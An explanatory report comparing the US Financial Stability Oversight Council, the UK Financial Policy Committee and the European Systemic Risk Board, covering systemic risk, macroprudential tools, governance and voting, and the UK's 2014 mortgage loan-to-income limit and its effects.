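# Financial stability councils compared: the US FSOC, the UK Financial Policy Committee and the European Systemic Risk Board

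## Why governments created councils for systemic risk

A financial stability council is a standing committee of a country's financial authorities, usually the central bank, the agencies that regulate banks and markets, and the finance ministry. Its members watch the financial system as a whole and act, or press others to act, when trouble in one part could damage the wider economy. Few countries had one before the 2008 financial crisis. Edge and Liang (2019), in *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks*, counted such committees in 11 of 58 countries in 2008 and in 47 of them ten years later. The United States has the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which the Treasury Secretary chairs. The United Kingdom has the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) within the Bank of England, and the European Union has the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB).

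All three councils exist because of systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads and damages the wider economy.

### Five banks and one bond

Take five banks. Each has $100 of assets, all in the same mortgage bond, and pays for them with $94 of debt and $6 of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. The regulator requires capital of 6% of assets. Now the bond loses 2% of its value. Each bank has $98 of assets and $4 of capital, a ratio of 4.1%, and has to repair it. It can raise about $2 of new capital, or it can sell bonds and repay debt until $4 is again 6% of what remains, which means shrinking to $66.67. Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2010), in *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation*, use these figures for a single bank. With five banks selling the same bond, the price moves. Suppose their joint sale pushes it down by 3%,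 and a second sale of the same size does so again. Each bank's books then run like this:

| Step | Assets | Debt | Capital | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100.00 | $94.00 | $6.00 | 6.0% |
| Bond loses 2% | $98.00 | $94.00 | $4.00 | 4.1% |
| Bank sells $31.33, repays debt | $66.67 | $62.67 | $4.00 | 6.0% |
| Price falls 3% | $64.67 | $62.67 | $2.00 | 3.1% |
| Bank sells another $31.33 | $33.33 | $31.33 | $2.00 | 6.0% |
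| Price falls another 3% | $32.33 | $31.33 | $1.00 | 3.1% |

Each bank has lost $5 of its $6. The original shock caused $2 of that loss, and the banks' effects on one another caused the other $3.

Suppose each bank's sale lowers the price by 0.6%, so that five sales lower it by 3%. If the other four hold, a bank ends the first round with a ratio of 5.4% if it sells and 4.1% if it holds. If the other four sell, it ends with 3.1% if it sells and 1.7% if it holds. Selling is better for each bank whatever the others do, so none of them made a mistake, but when all five sell, each ends one percentage point lower than if all five had held.

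If only one bank had taken the loss, stronger rivals could have bought its bonds. Hanson and colleagues think this kind of shrinkage is often healthy, because business passes from weak firms to strong ones. The damage comes when the natural buyers are selling too. It spreads to the rest of the economy through lending, because if a distressed bond offers a 20% return, a bank with spare cash has little reason to make a new business loan for much less.

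Banks could have avoided all of this by raising new capital. But once a bank is in serious trouble, its shareholders would rather shrink it, because much of the value of new money goes to existing creditors, whose claims come first. In good times, banks prefer short-term debt because it is cheaper than equity. A bank that borrows more keeps the saving, but other holders of the same assets bear part of the cost because they will face lower prices in a crisis.

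The mechanism is better established than its size. In *Vulnerable Banks*, Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2011) estimate its effects from balance-sheet data. Their formula takes a shock, calculates what each bank must sell to return to its old leverage (debt relative to capital), applies an assumed price impact, and adds up the losses on everyone's holdings. In *Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk*, Duarte and Eisenbach (2013) applied a version of it to US bank holding companies and found that vulnerability to such sales began climbing quickly in 2004 and peaked in 2008 at three times its 1999 level. Such an index could have given years of warning, though they built theirs with hindsight. The least reliable input is the price impact. One estimate they cite for corporate bonds is 0.075% per $10 billion sold. At that rate, the 3% fall in the example would take $400 billion of sales. Estimates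 for some other assets are far higher. Duarte and Eisenbach therefore track changes in their index and put little weight on its level. Regulators have kept using the approach. A Federal Reserve staff note (2020) applies it to American banks and to the US holding companies of foreign ones.

### Sound firms and a sound system

The regulator in the example was practising microprudential regulation, which aims to keep individual firms sound. Such a regulator cares whether each bank gets back to 6%, but not how. Macroprudential policy aims to keep the whole financial system stable, so it matters a great deal whether the banks get there by raising capital or by dumping bonds.

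The distinction between microprudential and macroprudential supervision predates the crisis. Crockett (2000), in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, a speech he gave as head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor gives equal weight to each security, while a macroprudential one looks at how the whole portfolio performs. Crockett criticized the maxim that the system is safe as long as every firm in it is sound. Following it means trying to prevent every failure, although the occasional failure of a firm does no great harm and preventing it weakens market discipline. It also does too little to protect the system, because firms that pursue their own soundness by selling into a falling market, or by cutting off credit in a recession,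 can make every firm less sound.

Borio, a BIS economist, argued that a microprudential approach treats risk as coming from outside, while a macroprudential approach treats it as partly the product of firms' own behaviour. In *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, Borio (2003) explains that microprudential requirements are built from the bottom up, bank by bank, while macroprudential requirements start with the loss the whole system can bear and divide it according to what each firm contributes. As an example of the two approaches conflicting, he cites the United States in the early 1990s, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank supervisor, was tightening its standards on real estate exposures and the Federal Reserve worried that this would raise overall risk.

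### The risks nobody owned

So the idea was on record at the Bank for International Settlements well before 2008, but no authority had the job of acting on it.

In Britain three authorities shared responsibility for financial stability. According to the UK government's *A new approach to financial regulation* (2010), the Bank of England had nominal responsibility for stability but no tools to pursue it. The Financial Services Authority had the regulatory tools, and a remit that ran from the largest investment banks to the smallest high-street advisers. The Treasury maintained the legal framework but had no clear responsibility for a crisis that put tens of billions of pounds of public money at risk. This was a new government's assessment of its predecessor's system, and it is somewhat harsh, as one would expect. But the Authority's own chairman, Adair Turner, and a deputy governor of the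 Bank, Paul Tucker, had already identified the same fault. They called it "underlap", meaning that none of the agencies was watching the system as a whole. The government created the FPC to do so.

The US had more regulators, with odder gaps between them. The US Treasury's *Executive Summary of Financial Regulatory Reform*, from June 2009, lists several of these gaps. AIG, an insurance group that needed emergency government funding in 2008, escaped strict supervision of the whole group because the law did not count the deposit-taking firms it owned as banks. Investment banks could choose a different regulator with looser limits on borrowing. Money market funds, where savers and companies keep cash, were vulnerable to runs. Hedge funds had no supervisor. The Treasury proposed a council of regulators to fill the gaps and spot emerging risks, and this became FSOC.

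According to the same document, some of the failures came from capital requirements that were too low at firms that did have a regulator, not from gaps in regulation. A council can help with that only if it can get the requirements changed.

### The tools

*Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (2016), by the International Monetary Fund, the BIS and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators internationally), divides systemic risk into two kinds. One builds up over time, as credit and asset prices reinforce each other. The other comes from the structure of the system at any moment, including which firms hold the same assets and which are so central that their failure would endanger the system. Most macroprudential tools mainly address one or the other.

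The countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) is extra capital that banks must hold as risks build up and that the authorities release in a downturn. If the five banks had faced a requirement of 8% in the good years, including a two-point buffer, a loss of $2 would leave each with $6 of capital on $98 of assets, or 6.1%. Releasing the buffer would lower the requirement to 6%, so no bank would have to sell assets. But Hanson and colleagues point out that in a panic lenders may insist on more capital than regulators do, and then a release achieves nothing. If lenders insist on 8% in bad times and banks should be able to lose 4% of their assets without shrinking, the requirement in good times has to be 12%. With losses of 7%, the IMF's estimate for US banks between 2007 and 2010, it has to be 15%, so a buffer of one or two points is small by comparison.

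A borrower-based measure limits a loan relative to the borrower's income, debt payments or property value. A cap of 90% of a home's value lets a family borrow $270,000 against a $300,000 house. A cap of 4.5 times income limits the same family to $225,000 if it earns $50,000. Authorities often combine these measures because a family can get around a value cap by taking an unsecured loan for the deposit, but a limit on total debt payments also covers that loan. These measures protect borrowers first and lenders indirectly. According to IMF-FSB-BIS, they also have a relatively strong effect on how much credit flows, which is largely why they are contentious.

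A leverage limit caps a firm's assets as a multiple of its capital, however risky those assets are. The 6% rule in the example caps assets at just under 17 times capital. Ordinary capital requirements weight assets by risk, so a bank needs less capital against assets that regulators think are safe. A leverage limit is useful when regulators misjudge which assets are safe.

Designation, FSOC's decision to place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision, is the most direct response to AIG. One ground for designation, which closely matches the five-bank problem, is that quickly selling the company's assets would push down prices and cause losses at other firms with similar holdings. FSOC used an early version of Duarte and Eisenbach's measure when it designated AIG and MetLife.

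### Too slow, or too powerful

A committee that has a tool may still not use it. Inaction bias is the tendency to delay tightening because its costs are immediate and visible while its benefits are distant and uncertain. Raising the five banks' requirement to 8% in a boom makes loans more expensive within months, and borrowers notice. The benefit is avoiding a fire sale perhaps ten years later, for which the committee will get no credit. Crockett also observed that the usual indicators of risk are at their lowest around the peak of the cycle, when loan losses are small and asset prices high, so the case for tightening looks weakest about when it is strongest.

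Edge and Liang compare this with the older problem of politicians influencing interest rates. A government that presses its central bank to push unemployment below its natural rate gains nothing in the long run, because people come to expect the inflation and adjust their wages and prices. Economists used this argument to support independent central banks. It is less clear that expectations undo the gains from a credit boom, which may well bring extra jobs while it lasts, even if everyone knows the government likes booms. If so, politicians face a stronger temptation than in monetary policy, and the case for giving the job to unelected officials is also stronger.

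Others worry that giving central banks macroprudential powers weakens democratic control. The economist Charles Goodhart, quoted by Edge and Liang, wrote in 2010 that giving a central bank control of both interest rates and macroprudential regulation "just vests too much power in a non-elected body." After leaving the Bank of England, Tucker agreed that central banks have the skills and independence but still wanted elected officials to have a role, because these policies can steer the credit cycle and shift money between groups of people. Similar concerns arose in 1969, when Congress passed the Credit Control Act, which allowed the President to give the Federal Reserve wide control over lending. Republican members of the Joint Economic Committee called it "heady power for the Fed."

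How much say elected politicians should have depends largely on the tool. Few voters have a view on whether a bank should hold 10% or 11% capital, but a cap on mortgages relative to income falls hardest on people with modest earnings and no property, and sometimes determines who can buy a home in a given year. Such a cap is a technical safety rule, but elected politicians will want a say in it, and it is hard to argue that they shouldn't have one.

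### Three grades of power

How much a council can do about systemic risk depends on its legal powers over other agencies. The IMF, FSB and BIS sort these powers into three grades.

A committee with a hard power can set a tool itself or use a power of direction to make a regulator do so. In the example, the committee would raise the five banks' requirement from 6% to 8% or order the bank regulator to do it. A semi-hard power lets the committee make recommendations on a "comply or explain" basis ("act or explain" in the ESRB's documents). The committee would recommend 8%, and the regulator would have to either adopt it or justify not doing so. A soft power covers warnings, advice and coordination. The committee might publish a report pointing out that five banks own the same bond, and take no further action.

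Soft powers, such as the power to make recommendations, are weaker than hard powers but still useful. Hard powers are fast but narrow, because lawmakers usually attach them to a short list of tools. A recommendation can cover almost anything, leaves the regulator its independence, and may help a regulator who already wants to act withstand pressure from the industry. It can also address problems outside any financial regulator's authority, such as a tax rule that rewards borrowing. But the IMF, FSB and BIS think soft powers alone are unlikely to be enough, and 34 of the 47 committees that Edge and Liang examined had nothing stronger.

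### A yardstick for the cases

A council's legal powers say what it could do. To judge what it did, the same six questions can go to every case:

1. When did officials first name the risk in public?
2. Who had the legal power to act on it at that point?
3. What did the council issue: a warning, a recommendation, a direction, or a rule of its own?
4. What came to bind firms?
5. How long did it take to get from the first date to the binding rule?
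6. Did the rule last?

Choosing the first date takes some judgement. It is fairer to start from an official statement that a particular market has a particular weakness than from a general remark about markets, such as Crockett's description of fire sales in 2000. The fourth question is stricter than it looks because a council's annual report binds nobody, and a recommendation binds firms only once a regulator has written it into a rule and the rule has taken effect. A rule can also be legally binding but affect hardly anyone at first. Ireland and the UK, for instance, set their mortgage limits at levels that most borrowers would not reach straight away, expecting the limits to restrict more borrowers if lending got looser. Such limits are treated as binding rules here, though they would show up little in a count of refused loans at first.

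A faster rule isn't necessarily better, since taking four years may improve a rule and a quick one may be a mistake that has to be undone. Answers to the six questions can show whether a diagnosis led to an obligation on firms and, if it didn't, where the process stalled. They can't settle whether a rule prevented a crisis, because there is no record of a fire sale that never happened.

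## How the three bodies are built

Each council has a founding law that sets its purpose, its members and what it can make other agencies do. FSOC's is Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and govinfo's *Financial Stability Oversight Council established* contains its opening sections. The FPC's is the *Bank of England Act 1998*, to which the Financial Services Act 2012 added a part on financial stability. The ESRB's is Regulation 1092/2010, which EU legislators partly revised in 2019. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2009)499* contains the original text.

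### What the laws ask for

FSOC has three purposes. The first is "to identify risks to the financial stability of the United States", whether they come from large, interconnected financial companies or from outside finance. The second is to promote market discipline by ending the expectation that the government will rescue large financial companies. The third is "to respond to emerging threats to the stability of the United States financial system". The focus on large companies and rescues is unsurprising in a law that Congress passed less than two years after the rescue of AIG.

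The FPC has the most demanding mandate of the three bodies. Its main job is to help the Bank of England protect and enhance financial stability, which the Act describes as identifying and monitoring risks and taking "action to remove or reduce" them. The Act's examples of such risks include connections between institutions and "unsustainable levels of leverage, debt or credit growth". The ESRB oversees the financial system of the whole EU in order "to contribute to the prevention or mitigation of systemic risks to financial stability".

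The FPC's mandate also covers growth most fully. Subject to its stability objective, the FPC must support the government's economic policy, "including its objectives for growth and employment". The Treasury must tell the committee at least once a year what that policy is. It can also send the committee recommendations, which the committee must either follow or give written reasons for not following, so the FPC is itself subject to a form of comply or explain.

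Under a separate clause, the FPC's stability objective does not authorise it to act in a way likely to do significant harm to the financial sector's capacity to contribute to growth "in the medium or long term". This limit is weaker than it looks, because the committee itself judges whether the harm is likely, and a measure that slows lending for a year or so would probably not count.

The ESRB's growth clause is vaguer. It says the board should help the EU's internal market work smoothly and thereby "ensure a sustainable contribution of the financial sector to economic growth". Dodd-Frank gives FSOC no growth objective, only a duty to advise Congress on ways to improve the efficiency, competitiveness and stability of financial markets. But in March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose guidance that would make growth part of its work. According to *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed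 FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a law firm's summary (a "SIFI" is a systemically important financial institution), FSOC would count "impediments to economic growth and economic security" when it looks for risks to stability. Overly strict regulation could then be a stability risk. This goes beyond the statute's focus on companies in distress, and FSOC proposed to make the change by rewriting its own guidance, whereas Britain's growth objective is in an Act of Parliament.

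### Who sits and who votes

FSOC has ten voting members. The Treasury Secretary is chair. Eight others run federal agencies:

- the Federal Reserve
- the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency
- the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau
- the Securities and Exchange Commission
- the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation
- the Commodity Futures Trading Commission
- the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac
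- the National Credit Union Administration

The FSOC's tenth voting member is an insurance expert whom the President appoints, with the Senate's consent, for six years. Five more members advise without voting, including three state regulators, one each for banking, insurance and securities.

Ordinary FSOC decisions need a majority of the voting members then serving. With no vacancies that means six votes, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) fairly describes FSOC as a collaborative body, but most of the people voting on a recommendation run agencies that might receive one.

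The FPC has 13 members (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Reappoints Nathanaël Benjamin to FPC Through Dec. 3, 2029*, 2026). The Governor of the Bank of England chairs it, and five other members also work for the Bank: four deputy governors and an executive director for financial stability. The chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates markets and how firms treat customers, has a seat. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, appoints five external members. A Treasury representative also sits on the committee but cannot vote.

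The *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the Governor to seek consensus and to call a vote only if the committee cannot reach it. When judging whether there is consensus, the Governor must disregard the Treasury representative's view. A vote needs a simple majority of those present, and the chair has a second, casting vote in a tie. The Bank's staff hold six of the twelve votes, so they cannot lose if they all attend and agree. They may disagree, however, and the quorum must include at least one of the Chancellor's appointees. If the Treasury creates another deputy governor with a seat on the committee, the Act allows it to add an outsider too, which gives some protection against the Bank packing the committee.

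Ministers and civil servants cannot take the outside seats, but the government influences the committee by helping to choose its members. In September 2025 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, appointed one outside member and gave another a second term (Bank of England, *Stephen Blyth appointed, and Randall Kroszner reappointed*, 2025). Ministers also have a say in who fills the Bank's own seats. The King appoints the deputy governor for prudential regulation on the recommendation of the Prime Minister and the Chancellor (UK government, *Braddick to take the helm at the UK's banking watchdog*, 2026).

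The ESRB's General Board is far larger. ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a review by a group of its own senior members, counts 78 member institutions and 37 votes. The votes belong to:

- the President and Vice-President of the European Central Bank (ECB)
- the governors of the 27 national central banks
- one member of the European Commission
- the heads of the EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets
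- the chair and two vice-chairs of a scientific advisory committee
- the chair of a technical advisory committee

The President of the ECB chairs the ESRB by statute. National supervisors attend without a vote. The ECB's banking supervision arm and the Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, joined in 2019 and also attend without a vote.

Central bankers therefore have at least 29 of the 37 votes, enough to carry any decision without other members' support. Finance ministries have no vote. All members must act "solely in the interest of the Union as a whole" and refuse instructions from their governments. This duty is hard for a governor to meet when the board is considering a warning about the governor's own country. According to the review, majority voting deals with this problem because no single member can block a warning or recommendation.

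### Staff and data

The FPC uses the Bank's staff. It usually meets in four rounds a year, each beginning with about two weeks of briefings by officials from the Bank and the FCA. Outside members have a dedicated support unit, and HM Treasury's *External Member* (2026), a recruitment notice, lists the job as 92 days a year for £102,000. Much of the committee's information comes from the Bank's market intelligence and from its supervisors in the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that regulates banks and insurers. If the PRA cannot demand data from a type of firm, the FPC can recommend that the Treasury extend the PRA's powers to cover it.

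FSOC depends on its members for resources. Federal agencies may lend it staff, money and facilities, and its federal members get no extra pay for serving. It can get data from the agencies and, if that is not enough, direct the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury unit that Dodd-Frank created, to collect it from bank holding companies and nonbank financial companies. This power is wide on paper because it reaches firms that no member agency supervises.

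Of the three bodies, the ESRB has the hardest time getting data. It first asks the three EU supervisory authorities, usually for totals that don't identify individual firms. If they can't supply the data in time, it may ask central banks, national supervisors or statistics offices, and then the country concerned. To request data on a single firm, it must explain why that firm matters to the financial system and consult the relevant EU supervisory authority, which can send the request back for more justification.

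For the five banks with the same bond, a total would show $500 of mortgage bonds but not which banks were close to the capital limit that triggers selling. The 2024 review called for a change in the law that would give the ESRB detailed data automatically. It also described the resources of the ESRB's secretariat as scarce and listed 47 places where EU legislation requires the ESRB to give opinions, offer consultations or otherwise take part. Some of that work presumably takes resources away from looking for risks.

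### How the FPC gives an order

The FPC can direct regulators to use a tool only after the Treasury has made an order that describes the tool, known as a "macro-prudential measure", and states whether it applies to the PRA, the FCA or both. Before making the order, the Treasury must consult the FPC, or just the Governor if waiting would endanger stability. Both Houses of Parliament normally have to approve a draft. In an emergency the Treasury can make the order first, but it lapses after 28 days, not counting longer recesses, unless both Houses approve it.

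Once a tool is on the list, the FPC publishes a statement of how it expects to use it, though in urgent cases it can act first. It can then direct the PRA or FCA to apply the measure to all the firms they regulate or to a class of them, but not to a named firm. It must explain its reasons and, where reasonably practicable, estimate the costs and benefits. The regulator must then comply "as soon as reasonably practicable", even if it would have preferred to do something else, and report back. The FPC reviews every twelve months whether to revoke the direction.

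The regulator still writes the rule. The FPC cannot use a direction to specify how the regulator must act or set a deadline, though it can add recommendations about both. Nor can it direct a regulator to act outside the regulator's powers. To save time, the Treasury's order can waive some of the usual procedural requirements for regulators.

The FPC can make recommendations on anything not on the list. Its recommendations to the PRA and FCA may concern any of their functions, but again only for classes of firm. If the FPC expressly invokes the comply-or-explain duty, the regulator must act on the recommendation as soon as reasonably practicable or tell the committee how far it has not done so and why. The FPC can also make recommendations to the Treasury, for instance to add a tool to the list or bring a new activity under regulation, and to anyone else, though these other recipients have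 no duty to reply.

The countercyclical capital buffer is a separate case. The FPC sets its rate itself.

### FSOC's designations and recommendations

Designation, by contrast, applies only to named companies. FSOC first evaluates a nonbank financial company using public and regulatory information, and may then vote to open a more detailed review. If that review points to a threat, the council votes on a proposed designation, the company can ask for a hearing, and the council takes a final vote. Designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary's. When all ten voting seats are filled, that means seven votes. The company can challenge the decision in court.

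A designated company must meet the Federal Reserve's enhanced standards. FSOC can recommend standards on matters such as capital, borrowing and liquidity, but the Federal Reserve writes them.

The statute on designation has not changed, but FSOC has repeatedly revised its guidance on how to use it. It issued guidance in 2012, replaced it in 2019, largely reversed that in 2023, and in 2026 proposed to go most of the way back to the 2019 version. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, these changes have followed changes of administration. The 2026 proposal would keep the power to designate companies but add several points at which the process could stop before designation. The council would look first at risky activities across the market. It would consider designating a company only if other regulators could not deal with the risk, and then only if the expected benefits justified the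 costs. In the first stage of a review, it would also identify steps that the company or its regulators could take and that it expected to fix the problem within 180 days.

Section 120 of Dodd-Frank lets FSOC recommend that the responsible regulators apply new or stricter standards to an activity or practice that could spread serious credit or liquidity problems among financial companies and markets. FSOC must first consult those regulators and invite public comment. The law sets no special voting threshold, so a majority is enough and the Treasury Secretary could in principle be outvoted. Each regulator then has 90 days to adopt the standards, or similar ones that FSOC accepts, or explain in writing why it won't. The IMF, FSB and BIS call this kind of power semi-hard. If no regulator is responsible for the activity, FSOC can only ask Congress to legislate.

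### Warnings and recommendations from the ESRB

The ESRB can issue a warning when it sees a significant systemic risk, and can recommend action to address it. It may address warnings and recommendations to the EU as a whole, member states, the EU's supervisory authorities or national ones. It may also recommend legislation to the Commission. Each recommendation must include a timetable, whereas the FPC's directions, though binding, cannot set a deadline.

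An ESRB warning needs a simple majority of the voting members present. Adopting a recommendation takes two-thirds of the votes cast, as does publishing either a warning or a recommendation. The normal quorum is two-thirds of the voting members, or 25 of 37. If only 25 attend and all of them vote, 13 can issue a confidential warning, and 17 can publish it or adopt a recommendation. If all 37 vote, the figures are 19 and 25.

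A confidential warning still goes to the Commission and to the Council, where the member states' ministers meet. A public one adds pressure from markets, newspapers and domestic politicians. Publishing a warning can also make things worse if it alarms depositors or investors, which may be why publication requires a larger majority.

The recipient of an ESRB recommendation must tell the ESRB and the Council what it has done in response, or give an adequate justification for doing nothing. If the ESRB finds the answer inadequate, it informs the recipient, the Council and, where relevant, the EU supervisory authority concerned. It cannot impose fines or write the rule itself. In an emergency, it can send the Council a confidential assessment, but the Council's ministers decide whether to declare an emergency.

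### One mortgage boom under three laws

Suppose lenders begin making riskier home loans. Within eighteen months, the share of new mortgages that leave the borrower with debts above five times income rises from 5% to 20%, and house prices climb. Banks make half of these loans, and independent mortgage companies, which take no deposits, make the rest.

In Britain, staff would present the figures at the FPC's next quarterly round. Rapid credit growth is one of the risks in its mandate, and since 2015 the Treasury's list of measures it can order has included limits on owner-occupiers' debt relative to income. The committee could direct the PRA and FCA to limit loans with high debt-to-income ratios to 10% of each lender's new mortgages. The PRA would have to write the rule for banks and building societies, and the FCA would have to write it for independent lenders.

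If the FPC also wanted to ban 40-year mortgages, it would need another route because mortgage length isn't on the list. It could recommend the ban to the FCA, which might decline and give reasons, or ask the Treasury and Parliament for a new tool. Either way, it would have to have regard to the principle that a restriction should be proportionate to its expected benefits, but the Act does not require it to prove that the benefits outweigh the costs.

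In the United States, responding to the same figures would involve several agencies. FSOC could use section 120 to recommend tighter standards to the three federal bank regulators, each of which could write a rule for its own banks or explain why not. Those rules would not cover independent lenders, which answer mainly to state regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Section 120 does not oblige either to respond. FSOC could try the Federal Housing Finance Agency instead. If Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stopped buying the riskiest loans, independent lenders would have much more trouble making them, because they sell most of their loans.

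FSOC could designate a very large mortgage company if seven members voted for it and the Treasury Secretary agreed. The Federal Reserve would then set standards for that company, which might make it safer without limiting its competitors' lending. Congress, or several agencies acting together, could make a rule for the whole market, but FSOC cannot order any of them to act.

In an EU country, the limit would have to come from national authorities. The ESRB might send a confidential warning that household debt is growing too fast, and publish it if little happened. It could also recommend, by a two-thirds vote, a limit on debt relative to income by a given date. The country's central bank or supervisor would write the rule if national law gave it the power. Some countries' authorities may lack that power, in which case the recommendation would have to ask the government to get a law through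 parliament first. The government could reply that its own measures are enough. If the ESRB disagreed, it could report this to the Council, but lenders would continue as before.

The main differences are these:

| | FSOC | FPC | ESRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | Dodd-Frank Act, Title I (2010) | Bank of England Act 1998, as amended in 2012 | Regulation 1092/2010, as amended in 2019 |
| Growth | Not in the law; in guidance proposed in 2026 | Secondary objective, plus a limit on harm to growth | Sustainable contribution of finance to growth |
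| Chair | Treasury Secretary | Governor of the Bank of England | President of the ECB |
| Votes | 10 | 12 | 37 |
| Central bank votes | 1 | 6 | At least 29 |
| Finance ministry | Chairs; can veto a designation | Attends without a vote | No vote |
| Data on single firms | From member agencies, or through the Office of Financial Research | From the Bank's supervisors and the FCA | By reasoned request, after consulting an EU authority |
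| Strongest power | Placing a named nonbank company under the Federal Reserve | Setting the countercyclical buffer; directing the PRA or FCA to use a listed tool | Recommending on an act-or-explain basis |
| Vote needed for it | Two-thirds of serving members, including the Treasury Secretary | Consensus, or a majority of those present | Two-thirds of votes cast |
| Comply or explain | Section 120 recommendations | Recommendations to the PRA and FCA | All recommendations |
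| Who writes the mortgage rule | Each federal agency for its own firms, or Congress | PRA and FCA | National authority or parliament |

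## The UK mortgage lending limits of 2014 and their later changes

The law that gave the FPC its powers came into force in April 2013, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). In June 2014 the committee recommended that lenders make no more than 15% of their new mortgages at 4.5 times the borrower's income or more, and that they test whether borrowers could still pay if interest rates rose. The limit on high loan-to-income (LTI) lending, known as the LTI flow limit, is still in force, though regulators have redesigned it. The recommendation to test borrowers against higher interest rates lasted eight years.

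### Two recommendations

The FPC's Financial Stability Report of November 2013 discussed two ways in which mortgages can damage the financial system, and the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee statement on housing market powers of Direction* (2014) describes both. First, mortgages are the largest class of asset that UK banks hold, so heavy defaults would directly reduce the banks' capital. Second, mortgages made up 80% of household debt, and people with large debts cut their spending sharply when something goes wrong, which deepens a recession and can then cause losses on other kinds of loan.

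The FPC aimed the LTI limit mainly at the second danger. A household that earns £50,000 and borrows £225,000, or 4.5 times its income, over 25 years pays £954 a month at a fixed rate of 2%. If the rate is 5% when the fixed period ends, the payment rises to about £1,315. The household will probably cover the extra £360 by giving up a holiday and keeping its old car, and its lender loses nothing. But if several hundred thousand households do the same in the same year, many other businesses lose customers.

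In its final form, the affordability test required lenders to check whether borrowers could pay their mortgage at 3 percentage points above the lender's reversion rate, which is the rate a borrower moves to when a fixed deal ends. With a reversion rate of 4%, the household above would have to show that it could pay £1,590 a month, the cost of its loan at 7%. Whether it passed would depend on its other spending, which the LTI ratio does not include.

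Both measures were recommendations, because in 2014 the FPC had no power of direction over mortgage lending. The PRA wrote the LTI limit into its rules for banks and building societies, and the FCA covered the remaining lenders with guidance issued in October 2014 (Prudential Regulation Authority, *High loan to income lending*, 2026). The limit therefore took about four months to go from recommendation to obligation, and about eleven months from the November 2013 report. The affordability test needed less work because, since May 2014, the FCA's rules had required lenders to have regard immediately to any FPC recommendation on the interest rate to use in such tests.

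The LTI limit did not apply to lenders with less than £100 million of mortgage lending a year, a threshold the regulators raised to £150 million in July 2025, according to the FCA (2025). It also excluded remortgages with no new borrowing. The limit applies to the number of loans, not their value. In the year to September 2025, by the FCA's figures, loans above 4.5 times income were 9% of new mortgages by number but 13% by value, because they averaged about £353,000 and the rest about £230,000. Value is arguably the better measure for a policy concerned with total household debt, and by value the market was much closer to the 15% limit.

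### Asking for the power to give orders

In June 2014, shortly before the FPC agreed its recommendations, the Chancellor, George Osborne, announced that he would give it new powers over the size of mortgages relative to incomes and house values, and asked it to say what it needed. In September the FPC asked for the power to direct the PRA and FCA to limit lending by loan-to-value ratio and by debt-to-income ratio. For buy-to-let mortgages, which landlords take out, the debt-to-income power would include a limit based on how well the rent covers the interest.

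The committee had just brought in a limit without any such power, so it had to explain its request. One reason was that regulators can carry out a direction faster than a recommendation. Delay does particular harm in housing, because buyers who hear that a cap is coming may rush to borrow before it arrives and push prices up further. The other reason was predictability, as the FPC's published statement on each power has to include the main indicators it will watch, so that lenders can see a tightening coming. The FPC thought this might restrain them before it had to act.

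The FPC also explained why its powers over bank capital, covered in the next section, would not be enough. Higher capital requirements may make mortgages more expensive, but a small increase deters few people during a boom, when confidence is high. Banks also need time to raise the capital. The requirements often depend on banks' own risk models, which may be unreliable, while a lending limit applies directly to new loans. The FPC asked only for the two kinds of limit. It argued that a short list of tools would make its decisions easier for the public to follow and spare lenders the cost of preparing for tools it might never use.

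The Treasury's list of areas where the FPC can give orders has included owner-occupiers' mortgages since 2015, and buy-to-let lending was added later. The FPC appears never to have used either power. It changed the 2014 measures in 2022 and 2025 by withdrawing or replacing a recommendation. One likely reason is that the heads of the PRA and the FCA sit on the committee and help to agree the recommendations their own agencies receive. The power to give orders may also make the regulators less likely to refuse a recommendation, but neither has refused one on mortgage limits, so there is no case to judge this by.

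### Who ran into the limit

Since 2014, about 43 lenders a year have been large enough for the limit to apply. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to CP6/26* (2026), they have together made an average of 850,000 new mortgages a year, of which 76,000 (8.9%) were at high LTI. The FPC's 15% limit would have allowed 127,500, so these lenders together have used about 60% of it.

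The limit was much tighter for some lenders. Most kept a safety margin below 15% to avoid an accidental breach, so the PRA treats any lender at 12.5% or more as constrained. By that definition, the limit constrained about five lenders in an average quarter, which together had 18% of the market. About thirty lenders have been constrained for at least a year at some point.

Whether a cap on lenders reduces borrowing or mostly moves it to other lenders depends on how often customers turned away by a capped lender can borrow elsewhere. The most useful evidence is a 2024 article by Peydró and colleagues in the *Review of Financial Studies*, which the FCA cites for its finding that the limit reduced access to mortgages for high-LTI borrowers and raised interest rates for some of them. The study uses the UK's register of individual mortgages to compare lenders that were close to the limit with lenders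 that were not, before and after 2014. The constrained lenders made fewer high-LTI loans and charged more for them. Other lenders in the same areas replaced much of this lending, but not to low-income borrowers, who ended up with less credit overall. House prices then grew more slowly in the areas where the constrained lenders had been more important.

This design is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because both groups of lenders faced the same economy and housing market. But because it compares lenders with each other and places with each other, it would miss an effect that reached every lender and every area equally. It is therefore less informative about the limit's effect on total household debt.

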